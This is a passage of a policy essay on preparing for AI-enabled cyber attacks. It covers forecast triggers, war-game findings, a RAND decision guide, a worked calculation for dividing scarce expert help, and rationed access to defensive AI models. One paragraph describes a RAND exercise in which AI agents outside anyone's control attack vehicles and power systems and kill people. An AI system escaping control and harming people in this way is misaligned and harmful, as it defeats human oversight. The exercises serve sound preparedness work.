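The UN's emergency fund tried the opposite in Bangladesh. Before the flood season, it agreed on a sum, a spending plan and the river forecast that would trigger the money. When the forecast reached that level in July 2020, the fund released $5.2m within about four hours. Ashley Pople and colleagues later found that families who received cash were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. This is the best evidence for a sheet like the utility's. However, the Bangladeshi planners could check their trigger against decades of river records, and nobody has such records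 for AI.

**Fear of false alarms.** In 1976 US officials feared a repeat of the 1918 flu and vaccinated more than 40 million people against a strain that never spread. The vaccine slightly raised the risk of a paralysing illness. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government, criticised officials for deciding to make the vaccine and to use it in one step. The officials could have made it, stored it and waited. The utility follows that advice by setting separate triggers for design and installation, with a stopping point between them.

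Delay can be worse than a false alarm. The World Health Organization waited until August 2014 to declare the West African Ebola outbreak an international emergency, although Médecins Sans Frontières had called it out of control in June. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press showed officials worrying about the political and economic effects of a declaration. They may also have been cautious because European parliamentarians had accused the agency in 2010 of exaggerating the swine flu threat.

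A manager at the utility faces a similar choice. If she orders the second layer and no attack comes, people will remember that she wasted £7m, but if she waits and one does come, she can say that every other utility waited too. The sheet makes the board responsible for that choice instead. After a false alarm, the directors should ask whether she followed the sheet, and revise its wording if that was at fault.

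### What exercises have shown

Rehearsals are a cheap way to find these faults. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe ran with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyber attacks. In the second of two turns, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost its influence over the first developer.

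The players had no agreed threshold for calling AI-enabled attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They could not decide whom to help first, because no agency had assessed how exposed critical infrastructure was. They also had to take the developer's word for how dangerous its model was. They found specific instructions for the most exposed organisations more useful than a general public alert or silence. The utility's sheet addresses the lack of a threshold on a small scale, and its inventory would help a ministry assess exposure.

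RAND has run American exercises in the same format, in which a crisis unfolds over two turns and the players advise the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs. In the scenario, a cyber attack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control.

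The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could not do both, so they looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They chose to harden defences around critical infrastructure, isolate suspect data centres and plan how to disable dangerous machines. They called these measures "no-regret" but did not calculate the regret of any option.

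They also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, and doubted that the government could coordinate a shutdown. In such a crisis, officials might ask the utility to disconnect within hours. A utility that had tested disconnecting could tell them how long it would take and which pumping stations would lose their flood alarms.

These results show what experienced people ask for under pressure, but the games did not test whether getting it would help. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in a single run. The other 33 were analysts, mostly from RAND. Analysts drew the findings from notes, and no comparison group played with a better plan. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025), by Predd, Chessen and Smith, which covers another scenario in the series, the players' advice depended on how much time they thought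 they had, and acting fast meant bypassing normal procedures. This supports agreeing on a fast procedure beforehand.

Coordination failed even among officials who practise it, in a NATO exercise described by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. One observer said that government ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". FDD (2026) attributes some of the difficulty to players being in several time zones, which would also be the case in a real attack.

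Human decision-makers may also be too slow. The PaperCut agents sometimes took over a network in five minutes, while the utility's sheet allows seven working days to confirm a signal and place the order. Breaking Defense reports that after a 2026 war game with technology companies, the US Army was considering a "risk continuum", which would set in advance how much freedom defensive AI agents have in peace and in war. The utility could let software cut off a single suspicious login at any hour but require a person to approve disconnecting the control systems.

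### RAND's decision guide for governments

RAND's *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) offers governments guiding questions in seven areas of policy. It starts from the position that nobody knows exactly what AI-enabled attacks will be able to do or when, but that governments should expect them and work out how they will make decisions. The table illustrates each area with a question about an invented case, in which a gang uses an open-weight model to break into 300 hospitals. The wording of the questions in the table is not RAND's.

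| Area | What a minister might need to settle |
|---|---|
| Private sector | Which companies can block the attack today, and who may ask them to? |
| Diplomacy | Would the country that shelters the gang help to stop it? |
| Law enforcement | Can police seize the gang's servers before it moves them? |
| Finance | Can banks and cryptocurrency exchanges freeze the ransoms? |
| Commerce | Do trade restrictions still matter once anyone can download the model? |
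| Military | How much harm would justify a counter-attack, and who would approve it? |
| Intelligence | How sure are analysts about who is responsible? |

Several of these answers depend on the answer to the last question, as the Robot Insurgency players found. The question of how to work with companies does not, so a government can settle that first. Hodgson and colleagues also recommend more war games, wider access to AI expertise, stronger critical infrastructure and careful use of AI in defence. Besides a list of questions, a government still needs trigger points, like those the European players lacked, to know when to act.

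### Dividing scarce help

A national government has to divide its experts as the utility divides its budget. Suppose it can lend out 20 teams for a year. Four large utilities need five teams each, while 100 small hospitals need one team for every five hospitals. Without help, a wave of automated crime would cost each hospital £2m and each utility £10m, while an attack by a hostile state would cost each hospital £0.4m and each utility £130m. Help halves an organisation's losses in either case.

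The table gives the country's total losses in millions of pounds. The expected loss is based on assumed chances of 10 per cent for the state attack and 90 per cent for the crime wave.

| Who gets help | Crime wave | State attack | Expected loss | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 utilities | 220 | 300 | 228 | 300 | 80 |
| 3 utilities, 25 hospitals | 200 | 360 | 216 | 360 | 60 |
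| 2 utilities, 50 hospitals | 180 | 420 | 204 | 420 | 120 |
| 100 hospitals | 140 | 540 | 180 | 540 | 240 |

The three rules lead to different plans. Under expected loss, every team goes to the hospitals, and this would hold until the chance of a state attack reached 25 per cent. Under the worst-case rule, every team goes to the utilities. Under minimax regret, the teams help three utilities and 25 hospitals, the same split that Manski's formula for mixing two options gives.

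The regret rule's compromise of helping three of the four utilities assumes that attackers don't choose targets according to who got help. If the state's hackers could see which utility had been left out and did all their damage there, protecting the other three would gain the country nothing. The total for that plan would rise to £555m and its regret to £255m, and helping all four would then have the smallest maximum regret. A government can reduce this risk by keeping the list of recipients secret.

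The comparison also includes only financial losses. If the minister doubled each hospital's losses to allow for delayed treatment, the minimax-regret choice would be two utilities and 50 hospitals. Some recipients would also have acted without help. A large utility can raise money from its customers, but a small hospital usually cannot. If the utilities would hire the same skills themselves, lending them teams prevents no losses.

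Legislators often prefer to allocate help by formula. In 2021 the US Congress set up a $1bn cyber security grant programme that required states to pass at least 80 per cent of the money to local governments and at least a quarter to rural areas. Such a rule is easy to check and guarantees small towns some money, but the shares do not depend on where an attack would do the most harm.

### Who got the strongest models

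AI companies have already had to ration early access to models that find software flaws. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before any public release. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, according to Fortune (2026). About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software joined them, and Anthropic promised up to $100m in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

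Starting with software makers makes sense under the expected-loss rule, because each repair can protect millions of customers. But hospitals still have to install each patch, and thousands of extra flaws mean more patches. The credits pay for running the model, not for the hospital engineers who install the patches.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that the programme had no members from power, water, healthcare or telecommunications until Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June. The new members came from more than 15 countries and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic had good reason to set these requirements, since attackers who broke into a member's systems could get access to the model. But the requirements also exclude the organisations with the weakest defences, which need help most.

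Organisations outside the United States depend on a foreign company for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. A small number of undisclosed Indian organisations have received access, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) urges the European Union to invest in its own AI defences and depend less on American models.

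OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers for vetted defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level restrictions on hacking, but in testing the model itself still responded to only 2 per cent of requests for advanced work. Daybreak Red gives access to the far more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios reported that OpenAI also lets firms such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build the models into products and services for their customers. A small hospital is therefore more likely to benefit through a supplier than as a member, if it can afford the supplier.

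Each company chooses who joins its own programme, and neither has to answer to the public for who it leaves out. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that the US government work with companies to identify and rank the flaws that need patching. The government could then give priority to products that hospitals and water companies use, even if those organisations never use the model.

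### Riding out the change or slowing it down

All the plans described so far take the pace of AI progress as given. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller defend that approach for national strategy. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They argue that if each great power believes the first to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage, an all-out race becomes dangerous in itself.

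Rideout draws on the Cold War, when a nuclear force that could survive a first strike gave the other side less reason to launch one. Under this strategy, the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep later options open, rather than to win the race or restrict its pace. Rideout applies the no-regret argument to a country, and it too may fall far short in the worst future.

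Others would rather spend on slowing the capability down or keeping it from rivals. Keeping it from rivals means controlling chip exports, guarding models against theft or restricting open-weight releases. A general slowdown would apply to every developer, including domestic ones. The forum essay *The Hopium Wars* criticises the plan for a coalition of democracies to pull ahead by securing its supply chain, arguing that only machines would win an AGI race between the United States and China.

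Opponents of a voluntary slowdown worry that China would not join in. In September 2026, President Trump responded to industry leaders who spoke of the need to slow AI development by announcing a new agency called AI Force (Lee, 2026, *Dark models*).

Preparation shortens the time to decide and install, and delay lengthens the attacker lag. Suppose a government could add four months to the lag. The delay would save the utility £2m if its second layer were at least four months late, and nothing if the layer were ready on time. An organisation with the same losses but no protection would save £4m.

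Delaying a model's release is therefore most valuable to the organisations that get no help. It protects all of them at once, while resilience has to be built one network at a time. But every developer whose model attackers could use has to cooperate. In the European exercises, one open-weight competitor was enough to undo the government's control. If a country relies on delay and a foreign company publishes a comparable model, the unprotected hospitals have neither the extra months nor working backups. Money spent on backups for these hospitals keeps its full value if the delay fails and most of its value if the delay succeeds, because ordinary criminals already attack hospitals.
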